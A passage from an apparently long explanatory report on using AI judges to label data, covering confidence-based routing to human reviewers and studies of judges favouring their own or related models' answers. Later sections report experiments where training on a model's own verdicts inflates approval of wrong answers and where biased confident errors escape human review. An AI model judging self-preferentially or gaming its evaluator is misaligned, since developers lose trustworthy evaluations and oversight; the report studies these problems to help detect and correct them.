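Some of that improvement may have come from practice. The follow-up was open to people who had taken part before, while the unassisted labels came from the first round. In a third round, with a more practiced pool, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% over the whole set. Routing then gave these results:

| Help for practiced raters | Combined accuracy |
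|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Everything, including verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Routing still beat the AI alone, but evidence no longer reliably helped. Showing everything lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The third round compares groups with similar experience, so it is the better guide to how much evidence helps a skilled reviewer.

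A bonus for accuracy was no substitute for practice. In another experiment, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right. Unassisted accuracy rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could be chance, and raters who saw the AI's verdicts still followed the wrong ones. Every form of help also made raters slower. A developer who sends low-confidence items to people is safest withholding the AI's verdict and checking from time to time whether the evidence is still worth the time it takes to read.

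### A threshold with a guarantee

A developer who picks the threshold that worked best on past data still doesn't know how good the AI's labels will be on new items. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, offer a way to set it so that the labels meet a chosen level of agreement with people. In their approach, called selective evaluation, an AI judge labels a preference pair only if it is confident enough, and otherwise abstains.

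The system first needs a reliable confidence score. When GPT-4-turbo was asked how sure it was, the figures were far too high, and so were the probabilities it gave to its own answers. An alternative method, called "simulated annotators", shows the judge model five preference pairs as one real annotator labeled them, then has it give probabilities for a new pair. The program repeats this with examples from four other annotators and averages the results. If the five probabilities for answer A are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the judge chooses A with a confidence of 0.7.

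On one dataset, this cut the average gap between GPT-4-turbo's confidence and its actual agreement with people from 0.217 to 0.095. In a control experiment with random labels on the examples, the gap was 0.113, almost as small. Most of the improvement therefore came from varying the examples in the prompt, and only a little from real annotators' preferences. Despite its name, the method may not reproduce the range of human opinion.

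The developer then sets the threshold with a sample of human labels, about 500 in most of the experiments. The program starts with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how often the judge disagrees with people on items above it. It uses that count to calculate a pessimistic upper limit for the true rate of disagreement. It lowers the threshold step by step as long as this limit stays within the target.

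Suppose the developer wants 90% agreement and accepts a 10% risk of missing that target. If 200 of the sampled pairs are above a given threshold, the judge may disagree with people on at most 14 of them, or 7%. If only 50 are above it, the judge may disagree on just one. These limits are stricter than 10% to allow for luck in the sample. When the team used the sample's disagreement rate without this allowance, GPT-4-turbo reached the target in only about half of the trials.

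The resulting guarantee is that, with at least 90% probability, the judge will match the human majority on at least 90% of the pairs it labels. This assumes that the new pairs come from the same population as the sample. The guarantee also takes the human majority as the standard, but for chatbot conversations each pair had only one human label, so the "majority" was a single person.

A higher target leaves more work for people. In the 2024 experiments on those conversations, Mistral-7B judged first, and its low-confidence pairs went to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4-turbo. All three models are now obsolete, so these figures are of historical interest, but the trade-off applies to any judge.

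| Target agreement | Pairs the AI judges labeled | Pairs left over |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79.1% | 20.9% |
| 85% | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| 90% | 48.1% | 51.9% |

Like any agreement score, the guaranteed figure is an average, so a judge that labels 1,000 pairs can reach 90% while matching people on only a third of 50 pairs about religion. The guarantee does not cover the pairs the judge leaves unlabeled, or show whether people do better on them. Those pairs are harder for people too. According to *Trust or Escalate*, an average of 81.5% of annotators chose the majority's answer on pairs the judges left, compared with 90.2% on pairs the judges labeled.

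To see what happens when new items differ from the sample, the team also set the threshold on answers from some chatbots and tested it on answers from others. The judges still met the target in at least 90% of trials, but at a target of 90% the share of pairs they labeled fell from 48.1% to 31.8%. This was a mild change, since the conversations came from the same website. The test gives little evidence about what would happen if users began asking about a subject absent from the sample.

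### Predicting who will be right

A confidence threshold uses an estimate of the AI's accuracy on an item but not of a person's. Suppose an AI labeler has a 60% chance of being right about item A and a 75% chance with B, while a person has a 55% chance with A and a 95% chance with B. A threshold of 70% sends A to the person, who will probably do worse, and keeps B. In an approach called learning to defer, the developer trains a router to estimate both probabilities. The router sends an item to a person when the expected improvement is worth the cost, so it would send B.

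Training data for the router is hard to get. It must include many past items that each have an AI label, an ordinary reviewer's label and a more reliable reference label. Without the reference labels, the router cannot learn where the reviewers make mistakes.

*The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial version used by the online furniture retailer Wayfair. The task is to decide whether a photograph meets eleven rules for a product's main image, such as having no overlaid text and showing enough of the product's front. A fast AI labeler and a slower one that reasons first are each right about 68% to 69% of the time. Lyu and colleagues trained a small router on 6,550 labeled examples to predict whether each labeler would succeed and whether both would fail. Items that both labelers would probably get wrong go to people.

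The team compared it with a plain threshold on the AI labelers' own confidence. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| | Sent to people | Reported accuracy | Accuracy of the AI labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 20.0% | 82.0% | 77.5% |
| Trained router | 21.7% | 82.8% | 78.0% |

The reported accuracy treats every human-reviewed item as correct. The router sent people slightly more items, which alone could account for its lead. If people were right on only 90% of the items they received, the two totals would be about 80.0% and 80.6%. The router more clearly reduced computation, because it used the slower labeler less often. The experiment is not a full test of learning to defer, since the router does not predict when people will make mistakes. Still, the results suggest that a trained router may find errors only slightly better than a simple threshold does.

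### A second model's opinion

A developer without thousands of labels can run two AI models and send a person any item on which the models disagree. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) used this method to transcribe French medical directories from 1887 to 1906. If two models from different companies read a name or address the same way, the program accepts their reading. Otherwise, a person looks at the page. A second pair of models and another reviewer do the same work, and an expert settles any differences between the two results.

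On a test page with 380 entries to transcribe, the reviewers had to check 70 and 100 of them, and the expert 16. Single models got between 4.4% and 14.1% of words wrong, and the final transcription got 0.3% wrong. The method can miss an error when both models in a pair make it. In one of the two remaining mistakes, both models misread a hyphen in the name Taibout as a faded letter and wrote "Taitbout". Because they agreed, no reviewer saw the entry at that stage.

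The models initially agreed on between 75% and 80% of entries. Yi then kept 60 of the 210 columns, removing those with the least agreement, among others. In the full dataset, the models agreed on more than 85% of entries. A check of 60 accepted entries, one drawn at random from each column, found no errors. This is encouraging, but the error rate could still be as high as about 5%.

The method works well only if the models make different mistakes. If two AI judges each get 10% of yes-or-no labels wrong independently, both will be wrong on 1% of items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges. With that correlation, both judges would be wrong on about 2.9% of items. Adding more checks by similar judges may not help. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) proves that when judges share a bias, a system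 that treats each check as independent evidence can become ever more certain of a wrong label.

Another option is to have a second model look for mistakes. In *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o labeled images, texts and questions about images. A "critic" model then estimated the probability that each label was wrong, and people reviewed the labels most likely to be wrong. The best critic was usually a different model, although GPT-4o was nearly as good at checking its own labels. The study treats human labels as correct, so it tests whether critics can find labels that differ from people's, but not whether people's labels are right.

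Some systems send doubtful items to a stronger AI judge instead of a person. *Trust or Escalate* does this before abstaining, and *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* proposes it for reinforcement learning. The second condition applies here too, so the stronger judge has to be right where the cheaper one is wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch found that it often is not. On Jev's 84 most confident errors on graded items, three language models from their developers' cheaper ranges had given the same wrong answer in 96% of cases, compared with about 50% if errors were independent. Passing Jev's doubtful items to another AI judge cut costs by more than half on most of the datasets. But with these cheaper models as the fallback, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. With more expensive models from the same developers,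 the gain was at most 1.7 points over the best single judge from either price range.

When AI models make the same mistakes, a person who does not make them is a better fallback than a stronger AI judge.

### Recalibrating while people work

Uncertainty-based selection uses a fixed budget for human labels on the items about which the AI is least certain. *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (Takehi, Voorhees and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to the test sets that researchers use to compare search engines. Each label records whether a document is relevant to a question, and the AI gives a probability that it is.

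People's time is better spent on the documents whose relevance is truly uncertain, which may not be the ones the AI rates closest to 50%. If the AI overestimates relevance, for example, and only half of the documents it rates at 80% are relevant, then those are the uncertain ones. The method therefore starts with the AI's raw probabilities and learns to correct them as people label documents. It uses the corrected probabilities to choose further documents for people to label and, when the budget runs out, to label all the documents nobody has seen.

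On four test sets of 60,000 to 311,000 items, this method almost always did better than the alternatives, including selection by raw probabilities. The conditions were favorable because the person who had asked the question also judged the documents. That person knew best what they were looking for, so the human labels were right almost by definition. A crowd worker who labels a stranger's preference pair does not have that advantage.

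The human labels also come mostly from documents the AI is uncertain about. If the AI is certain but wrong about some type of document, few of those documents will reach a person, so there will be little data for correcting the conversion.

### What the signals detect

The case for asking a person may rest on disagreement among annotators, values, novelty or stakes. The signals detect these to very different degrees.

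| Signal | Disagreement among people | Values | Novelty | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's confidence | Partly | Only if the AI is unsure | Partly | No |
| Disagreement between models | Partly | Only if the models differ | Partly | No |
| Recalibrated uncertainty | Partly | If human labels reveal the gap | Only after people label new items | No |
| Learning to defer | Partly | If human labels reveal the gap | Only after people label new items | If the developer adds the cost of errors |

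Model confidence and disagreement between models work best on items that divide people, such as the pairs left over in *Trust or Escalate*. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), an AI judge decided which of two stories was more like a third. It matched human annotators 92.8% of the time when it reported the highest confidence, but only about as often as chance when it reported low confidence. However, high confidence does not show that people agree. On the datasets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items that had split the raters.

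New kinds of items are harder to route. AI judges were more often undecided about unfamiliar research ideas, so sending low-confidence items to people catches some new ones. A trained router is less suited to this because it estimates accuracy from past items, and there are none of a new kind. A developer can separately check how much each item differs from the validation sample and send the most unusual ones to people, however confident the AI is.

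None of the signals measures stakes unless the developer supplies the cost of an error. The developer can then apply the cost rule to each item and pay for a human label only when the expected saving from fewer errors exceeds the extra price.

A crowd worker's label on a TikTok comment costs 8.2 cents more than an AI's. Suppose the AI has a 5% chance of being wrong about one item, a person has a 2% chance, and an error would cost $1,000. Human labeling would reduce the expected cost of errors by $30, so the item should go to a person even though the AI is 95% confident. On another item, the AI has a 40% chance of error and a person 20%, but an error would cost only ten cents. Human labeling would then save two cents on average, less than the extra 8.2 cents, so the AI should keep the item. A rule that sent items to a person whenever the AI was less than, say, 80% confident would make the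 opposite choice in both cases.

Routing items by confidence fails most seriously on value questions. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. That is true of people's own preferences, though less so of a crowd worker guessing what tenants would want. Even where it is true, a confidence score does not identify those items. Suppose an AI judge is 95% confident in choosing the warmer answer in each of 300 preference pairs, but most people would choose the more accurate answer in 200 of them. All 300 pairs are above the threshold, so nobody reviews them, even though the judge is consistently applying a standard that people do not share.

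A second AI judge may not reveal the problem either. In the study of eight Indian languages, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the AI judges agreed more with each other than with people about whether a text sounded natural. Even the AI judge that agreed most with people agreed with them less than they agreed with one another. A program that looked for disagreement between the AI judges would have treated many of these texts as settled.

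To find such a gap, a developer needs human labels on items the AI is confident about, which is one purpose of random audits. People should also label each criterion in the rubric separately. In the deposit example, an AI judge might agree with people on legal accuracy but not on tone, and a single agreement score would hide the difference. A developer who knows this can let the AI keep labeling legal accuracy and send every judgment of tone to several people, regardless of the judge's confidence.

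## Do AI judges favour their own models' output?

An AI judge could favor its own answers, for example when a developer asks Claude whether Claude's answer or Gemini's is better. This bias would favor the same model every time, so it can change a ranking. A judge that is confident in its choice also won't send the pair to a person for review.

### A biased judge or a better model

Suppose an AI judge compares its own answers with another model's on 100 questions and picks its own 62 times. Its answers may be better. If people who don't know which model wrote which answer pick the judge's answers 55 times, only the difference of 7 is evidence of self-preference.

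| | Judge picks its own answer | Judge picks the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer the judge's answer (55 pairs) | 50 | 5 |
| People prefer the other answer (45 pairs) | 12 | 33 |

The judge gave itself 12 wins it didn't deserve and missed 5 it did, a net gain of 7 wins. The standard error of that difference is about four percentage points, so the gain could be due to chance. Four hundred pairs in the same proportions would halve the standard error.

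The judge may also have awarded the 12 undeserved wins because it is bad at these questions and would accept a bad answer whoever wrote it. To check, a researcher can replace the judge's own answer in each of the 45 pairs with a third model's answer that people also considered worse. If the judge picks the substitute 10 times, only 2 of the 12 undeserved wins suggest a preference for its own work.

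### What early studies could not tell apart

Researchers began reporting self-preference soon after AI judges came into use in 2023. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that the better a model was at recognizing its own news summaries, the more it favoured them. Wataoka and colleagues reported that GPT-4 preferred its own answers, and that AI judges rated predictable text higher than people did.

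Many early tests had no independent standard of quality, so a strong model that always chose its own answer over a much weaker model's would have looked extremely biased even if it was right every time. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with checkable answers to distinguish bias from correct judgment. Stronger models chose their own answers more often, but largely because those answers were better. Harmful self-preference remained mainly on questions that the judge itself had answered badly.

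Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added the substitute answers in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They repeated the experiments of four earlier studies with 37,448 comparisons and found that, on average, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. The results differed greatly between judges. The second column of this table gives the average probability that the judge chose its own answer when that answer was worse, and the third shows how far this exceeded the probability for a substitute.

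| Judge and task | Chose its own worse answer | Excess over a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B, mathematics | 28.3% | −2.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B, multiple-choice exam | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, multiple-choice exam | 62.0% | 19.3 points |

The average therefore combines judges that clearly favored their own output with judges that showed no bias or a bias against it. On the exam, the excess grew with the size of the Qwen model, although the last row is based on only 50 questions. The models are old. On open-ended tasks, other AI models decided which answer was worse. GPT-5 made that decision for the summaries, so GPT-4's negative result may partly reflect GPT-5's own bias.

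### Answers of equal quality

Another way to separate bias from quality is to compare only equally good answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of ten, and the team paired those whose scores differed by at most 0.25. Each model then judged its own answer against equally good ones, seeing every pair in both orders.

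LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in both presentation orders in 74.1% of pairs. When neither answer was its own, it chose a preselected one in both orders in 43.4% of pairs. The team uses the difference, 30.7 points, as its measure of bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −22.9 points, a bias against its own answers.

Of the 20 models, eight significantly favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers and three did neither. Seven of the 20 picked out a much better answer less than 80% of the time, so their figures mean little. Of the other 13, six favored their own answers by more than eight points, four favored other models' answers by more than eight, and three were close to neutral.

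The method relies on two AI judges to classify which answers are equally good. If they overrate Claude's style, the Claude answers they rate as equal are actually worse, and Claude is right to reject them when it is the judge. Three experts agreed with the team's classification on 79.8% of a deliberately difficult set. Subtracting the baseline also doesn't remove the effect of stylistic preferences. A judge that favours bulleted lists and also writes them will tend to choose its own answers even if it can't identify who wrote them.

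### Family preference

A judge may also favor models from the same developer or lineage. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of open-weight models. Judges from every family compared answers from each pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge assessed its own answers.

Awuni and colleagues tested whether a model family won more often with its own judge than with the other three. The last column of this table shows whether each judge gave its own family more wins than it gave the others, which doesn't separate bias from quality. That column is partly calculated from the study's figures.

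| Family | Wins with its own judge | Wins with the other judges | Family preference | Obvious test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | −0.4 points |

Qwen and Yi favored their own families equally as judges. The obvious test makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look fair because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. The average preference was 6.7 points, while the median gap between neighbors in the top ten of AlpacaEval, a popular leaderboard, was 1.09 points. The two measures differ, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

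The effect did not shrink when the team accounted for people's preferences on 248 of the pairs, although the two annotators agreed only moderately (kappa 0.48). The judges changed their verdict in 55.4% of pairs when the order changed. The team counted those pairs as ties, which lowers any measured preference, so the effect may be larger than 6.7 points for more consistent judges.

### Current models as medical judges

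*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent figures. Eight models answered 620 questions from practicing doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did on average, and the mean gap was 1.22 positions.

The positions below are calculated from the study's figures.

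| Judge | Position from other judges | Position from itself | Difference | Own answer beat a rival's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

The last column again shows that a win rate alone is a misleading measure of bias. Claude Opus 5 has the highest win rate, but the other judges also ranked its answers highest. Qwen 3.8 27B appears less biased because its answers were poor, yet it still ranked them higher than the other judges did. The differences don't allow a fair comparison of bias either, because Opus 5's answers already averaged second place, so its difference could hardly have exceeded one position.

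Raw scores can also be misleading. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points out of five lower than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 positions higher.

The study shows that AI judges rate their own answers more favorably than other judges do. Which ratings are right remains unclear because the physicians' review of the answers was incomplete. GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings of its own answers may reflect merits that the other seven models' ratings did not capture, though it is unlikely that all eight judges were right to favor their own answers.

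### Labels that read "yours" or "another model's"

Written answers carry traces of the model that wrote them. To remove these, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had ten models choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 prewritten sentences, then score one another's selections from 1 to 7. The selections contained none of the models' own wording, but each model had habits recognizable enough for a simple classifier to identify the source 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

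When the selections were unlabeled, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. The preference disappeared once the team accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections. On every criterion, at least 81% of those two judges' scores fell on two neighboring points of the scale. Kimi K2.6 had the largest apparent bias, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly.

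The team then told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or from "another language model", regardless of its true source. Judges scored the same selection 0.43 points higher when it was labeled as their own. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges raised the scores of selections labeled as their own and lowered the scores of those labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro only raised scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, but less for selections labeled as its own.

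In a second test with research proposals, labelling a proposal "yours" raised its overall score by about 0.2 points out of ten. The label also raised scores for novelty but slightly lowered them for feasibility.

When Ansari and colleagues showed judges the names of the models, self-preference instead fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. A model may not connect a name such as "Claude Opus 5" with itself, whereas "your own" is unambiguous. The tasks also differed: Ansari's judges ranked eight answers, while the other judges scored one selection at a time.

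### Preference leakage

A judge can also favor a model that learned from it. If a company trains a small chatbot on answers that GPT-4o wrote, then asks GPT-4o to compare that chatbot with a rival, GPT-4o may favor the chatbot. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is named for this bias, which arises when the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these "students". For a pair of judges, the leakage score starts with how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average under both judges, as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges, its average is 50% and the excess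 is 10 points, or 20% of the average. The score is the mean of this percentage across the two judges' students.

The team compared three kinds of relationship, using Mistral 7B as the student and the GPT and Gemini models as teachers and judges.

| Relationship between the judge and the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance: the writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
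| Same family and generation | 8.9% |
| Same family, different generation | 2.8% |

The bias barely weakened when it passed through an intermediate model. But it did not show up for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, whose score was close to zero with both students. These two judges may have had similar preferences, and the score measures only differences between judges.

The score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the teacher only labeled which of two answers was better, instead of writing answers for the student to learn from. In this experiment, AI-written answers passed on much more of what the judge favours than AI-labeled preference pairs did. The score also rose steadily with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data, with no safe threshold.

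These models date from 2024, and the newer evidence is less direct. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) collected 1.29 million scores that 12 models gave to one another's image captions. After adjusting for judge strictness and caption quality, they found that every model favored its own captions. An older model, LLaVA-1.5, also favored two successors that had reused parts of it or its training data. This is consistent with preference leakage, but the team did not train models to test for it.

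### Recognition, familiarity and shared beliefs

A judge may favor its own text because it recognizes it. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports that replacing just two words in an answer made judges worse at recognizing their own work and less likely to prefer it when it was wrong. The label experiment also shows that information about authorship alone can change a score. But bias can occur without recognition. In Li and colleagues' study, the judges identified their students' answers no better than chance, yet still favored them.

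A second explanation is familiar wording. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token, and it gives higher probabilities to text like its own. In Awuni and colleagues' study, text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable per token to that judge as other text. Controlling for predictability reduced the statistical effect of family by 61%. That does not prove that familiarity causes the bias, since something else could make a text both predictable and appealing to the judge. Replacing two words does not show whether familiarity or recognition is the cause, because it makes the text both less familiar and harder to recognize.

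Chae and colleagues consider familiarity an unlikely cause in their experiment, because each model's selections should have been familiar to it, yet it did not favor them. But the models had selected story ingredients and written none of the sentences, so the selections could be familiar without the wording being familiar. The result would also be expected if the bias normally comes from wording.

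Style and format seem to matter more than individual words. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers to neutralize style, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for the GPT and Gemini pair, and from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. Changing only the wording reduced the scores less, to 11.2% and 18.2%.

Shared training can produce the same mistakes as well as the same style. A model that has wrongly learned that every landlord has 30 days to return a deposit will write that in its answer and then mark it correct. It can do this without recognizing the answer as its own or favouring its wording. This would explain why harmful self-preference appears where judges answer badly, and why Roytburg and colleagues found that judges often accepted other models' wrong answers as readily as their own. No single experiment separates all these causes, and their importance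 probably varies by task.

### What the remedies leave in place

Hiding authorship is easy and prevents the effect of explicit labels, but it leaves most of the bias. The judges in Ansari and colleagues' main experiment were not told who wrote the answers and still favored their own. Paraphrasing answers to disguise their source is less dependable. It reduced differences between judges in one of Li and colleagues' experiments but did not help in another, which compared the judge's errors with people's choices.

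A judge from another model family avoids direct self-preference. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one family for judging, but warns that models share much of their training data. Models from different companies may also not be independent, since one company may have trained its model on another's output. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns that such models may agree because of that training. Koyama and colleagues found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 favored each other's captions, but could not determine why, because the companies do not disclose their training data.

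A panel of judges reduces the effect of any one member's preference. If one judge in four favors its own family by 6.7 points and the others are neutral towards that family, the panel's average favors it by about 1.7 points. When each of four competing families has one judge on the panel, these advantages roughly cancel, but a fifth family without a judge is at a disadvantage. Koyama and colleagues' combination of five judges had much less self-preference than its members and agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did. But a panel doesn't remove biases its members share, as Contreras points out and the study of eight Indian languages showed.

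AI judges can favour their own models' output even on checkable criteria, which leave less room for taste. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 judges on criteria that a program could verify, such as whether an answer contained no commas or whether code passed a test. They measured how often judges wrongly passed answers on criteria those answers had failed. On code, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own answers as with those of unrelated models.

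GPT-5 was right on 97% of all the criteria, so the problem is smaller than that ratio suggests. A strong programmer also tends to fail on difficult problems, where errors are harder to see, although Pombal and colleagues report that some self-preference remains after controlling for difficulty. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but only two results were statistically significant. It is safest to let the program check such criteria.

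On medical conversations, where many criteria are subjective, self-preference changed models' scores by up to ten points compared with the scores from a panel of AI judges. The bias was stronger for communication and emergency referrals than for accuracy. On the simple instructions, using a panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it. Asking judges about individual criteria on those instructions produced much less bias than asking which of two answers was better.

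Yang and colleagues also reduced bias by having judges choose the better answer on each of five qualities and then taking the majority. Bias fell by an average of 31.5% across four biased judges, but LongCat's fell by 69.9% and the other three averaged only about 19%. Giving the judge a list of criteria is not enough if it still ranks the answers as a whole. In the medical study, self-preference was 1.22 positions with such a list and 1.26 without it.

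Asking the judge to reason first does not reliably reduce self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects, with more bias in Qwen models. Yang and colleagues found that reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

Human labels can correct the bias even when nobody knows its cause. Li and colleagues used a separate set of labeled examples to adjust GPT-4's verdicts on answers from models trained on its output. This cut their measure of biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3, while an instruction in the prompt did not help.

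A developer who corrects a judge's scores with a random sample of human labels needs a separate correction for each model. Suppose the judge's acceptance rate is six percentage points too high for its own answers and accurate for a rival's. A single correction based on equal samples from both would subtract three points from each score, leaving the judge's own model with the same unfair advantage of six points. Separate corrections would remove that advantage, but people would have to label enough answers from every model in the comparison.

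## Can routing and retraining reinforce an AI judge's bias?

A developer who knows how far an AI judge favors its own kind of text can correct for it in a single evaluation. The bias is more worrying in a system that routes pairs by confidence and then trains new models on the labels, because it could feed on itself:

1. The judge is most confident about pairs in which one answer resembles its own writing.
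2. The router keeps those pairs for the AI and sends people the pairs about which the judge is unsure.
3. The labels train the next chatbot, whose answers move towards the judge's taste.
4. The developer may build the next judge from that chatbot, or train it on the same labels, so it inherits the taste.
5. More answers now look familiar to the judge, so people receive fewer pairs. They check only the pairs they receive and see no sign of a problem.

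### Errors that no reviewer sees

Suppose a developer has 10,000 preference pairs, and an AI judge labels 8,000 of them while people label the other 2,000. In 1,000 of the judge's pairs, one answer is in the judge's own style, and the judge is confidently wrong on 30% of these, or 300. Assume its other 7,000 labels are right. People will find none of the 300 errors, however carefully they check their 2,000 pairs, because all the errors are in the pairs the judge labeled.

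If people also check a random 2% of the kept pairs, or 160 pairs, about 20 will be in the judge's style, and about six of those 20 will have the wrong label. The chance of finding no errors is about 0.2%. But six errors in 160 is a rate below 4%, which a developer might accept. The bias becomes obvious only when someone sorts the audited pairs by style and sees six errors in the 20 pairs in the judge's style and none in the other 140.

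Now suppose the number of pairs in the judge's style doubles with each round of retraining, and the judge becomes confident about more pairs.

| Round | Pairs sent to people | Kept pairs in the judge's style | Confident errors | Errors expected in a 2% audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 6 of 160 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 600 | 12 of 170 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,200 | 24 of 180 |

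A developer without an audit might think the system was improving because it needs less human help each round. Even with the audit, the rise from 6 errors to 12 could easily be chance, though a rise to 24 would be hard to attribute to chance. The doubling is only an assumption, and the evidence on whether such biases grow is mixed.

### Ten rounds of self-correction

Scores can drift away from quality without any retraining. In self-refinement, a model writes an answer, criticizes it and rewrites it, and keeps the new version only if it scores that version higher. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran up to ten rounds of this with models that are now obsolete. A graduate student scored 50 of each model's Yoruba-to-English translations from the beginning and 50 from the end, on a scale from −25 to 0. The table shows how far the models' scores exceeded the student's.

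| Model | Before refinement | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |

The translations had not measurably improved. In one example, a sentence about four-month-old mice became a sentence about "four rats". GPT-4 reworded it twice without fixing the mistake and raised the score it gave itself from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at about −11.

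The rule for keeping revisions explains part of this growth. Even an unbiased judge sometimes scores a revision too high by chance, and the system then keeps that revision until a later one beats the inflated score. The experiment therefore shows that repeated selection by one judge inflates its scores, but it does not show that the judge's preference for its own style grows. Xu and colleagues found less inflation with larger models and with accurate external feedback.

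### Training a model on its own verdicts

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives the closest measurement of the loop with retraining. The model Qwen3 4B answered each grade-school math problem four times and judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. It then trained on pairs of answers, one accepted and one rejected, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. A program checked the final answers against the solutions, but only to measure the results.

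After two rounds of training, the model approved 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. When Zhou kept the original judge fixed, it still approved far more of the wrong answers that the model wrote after training, so the increase did not come only from a more lenient judge. Judges that had taken no part in the training also approved more of the wrong answers.

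| Judge | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, judging itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma all approve | 44% | 55% |

In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge approved, and the inflation disappeared. This is good evidence that training on the judge's verdicts caused the inflation.

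Zhou's setup was unusually favorable to the effect because it kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning. Approval cannot exceed 100%, so the gap between approval and accuracy can be at most the model's error rate. At 20% accuracy the gap can reach 80 points, and it reached about 74. When the model could reason, it was right about 84% of the time and the gap was under nine points. With Gemma as both model and judge, approval rose in only three of five runs. In a longer test with Qwen, approval leveled off at around 90% over five rounds.

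The risk is therefore greatest on tasks the model often fails, where a developer also has the most reason to want human labels. The experiment had no router or human reviewers, so it shows how training can exploit a judge's mistakes but not whether routing hides those mistakes.

### Does a trait grow from one generation to the next?

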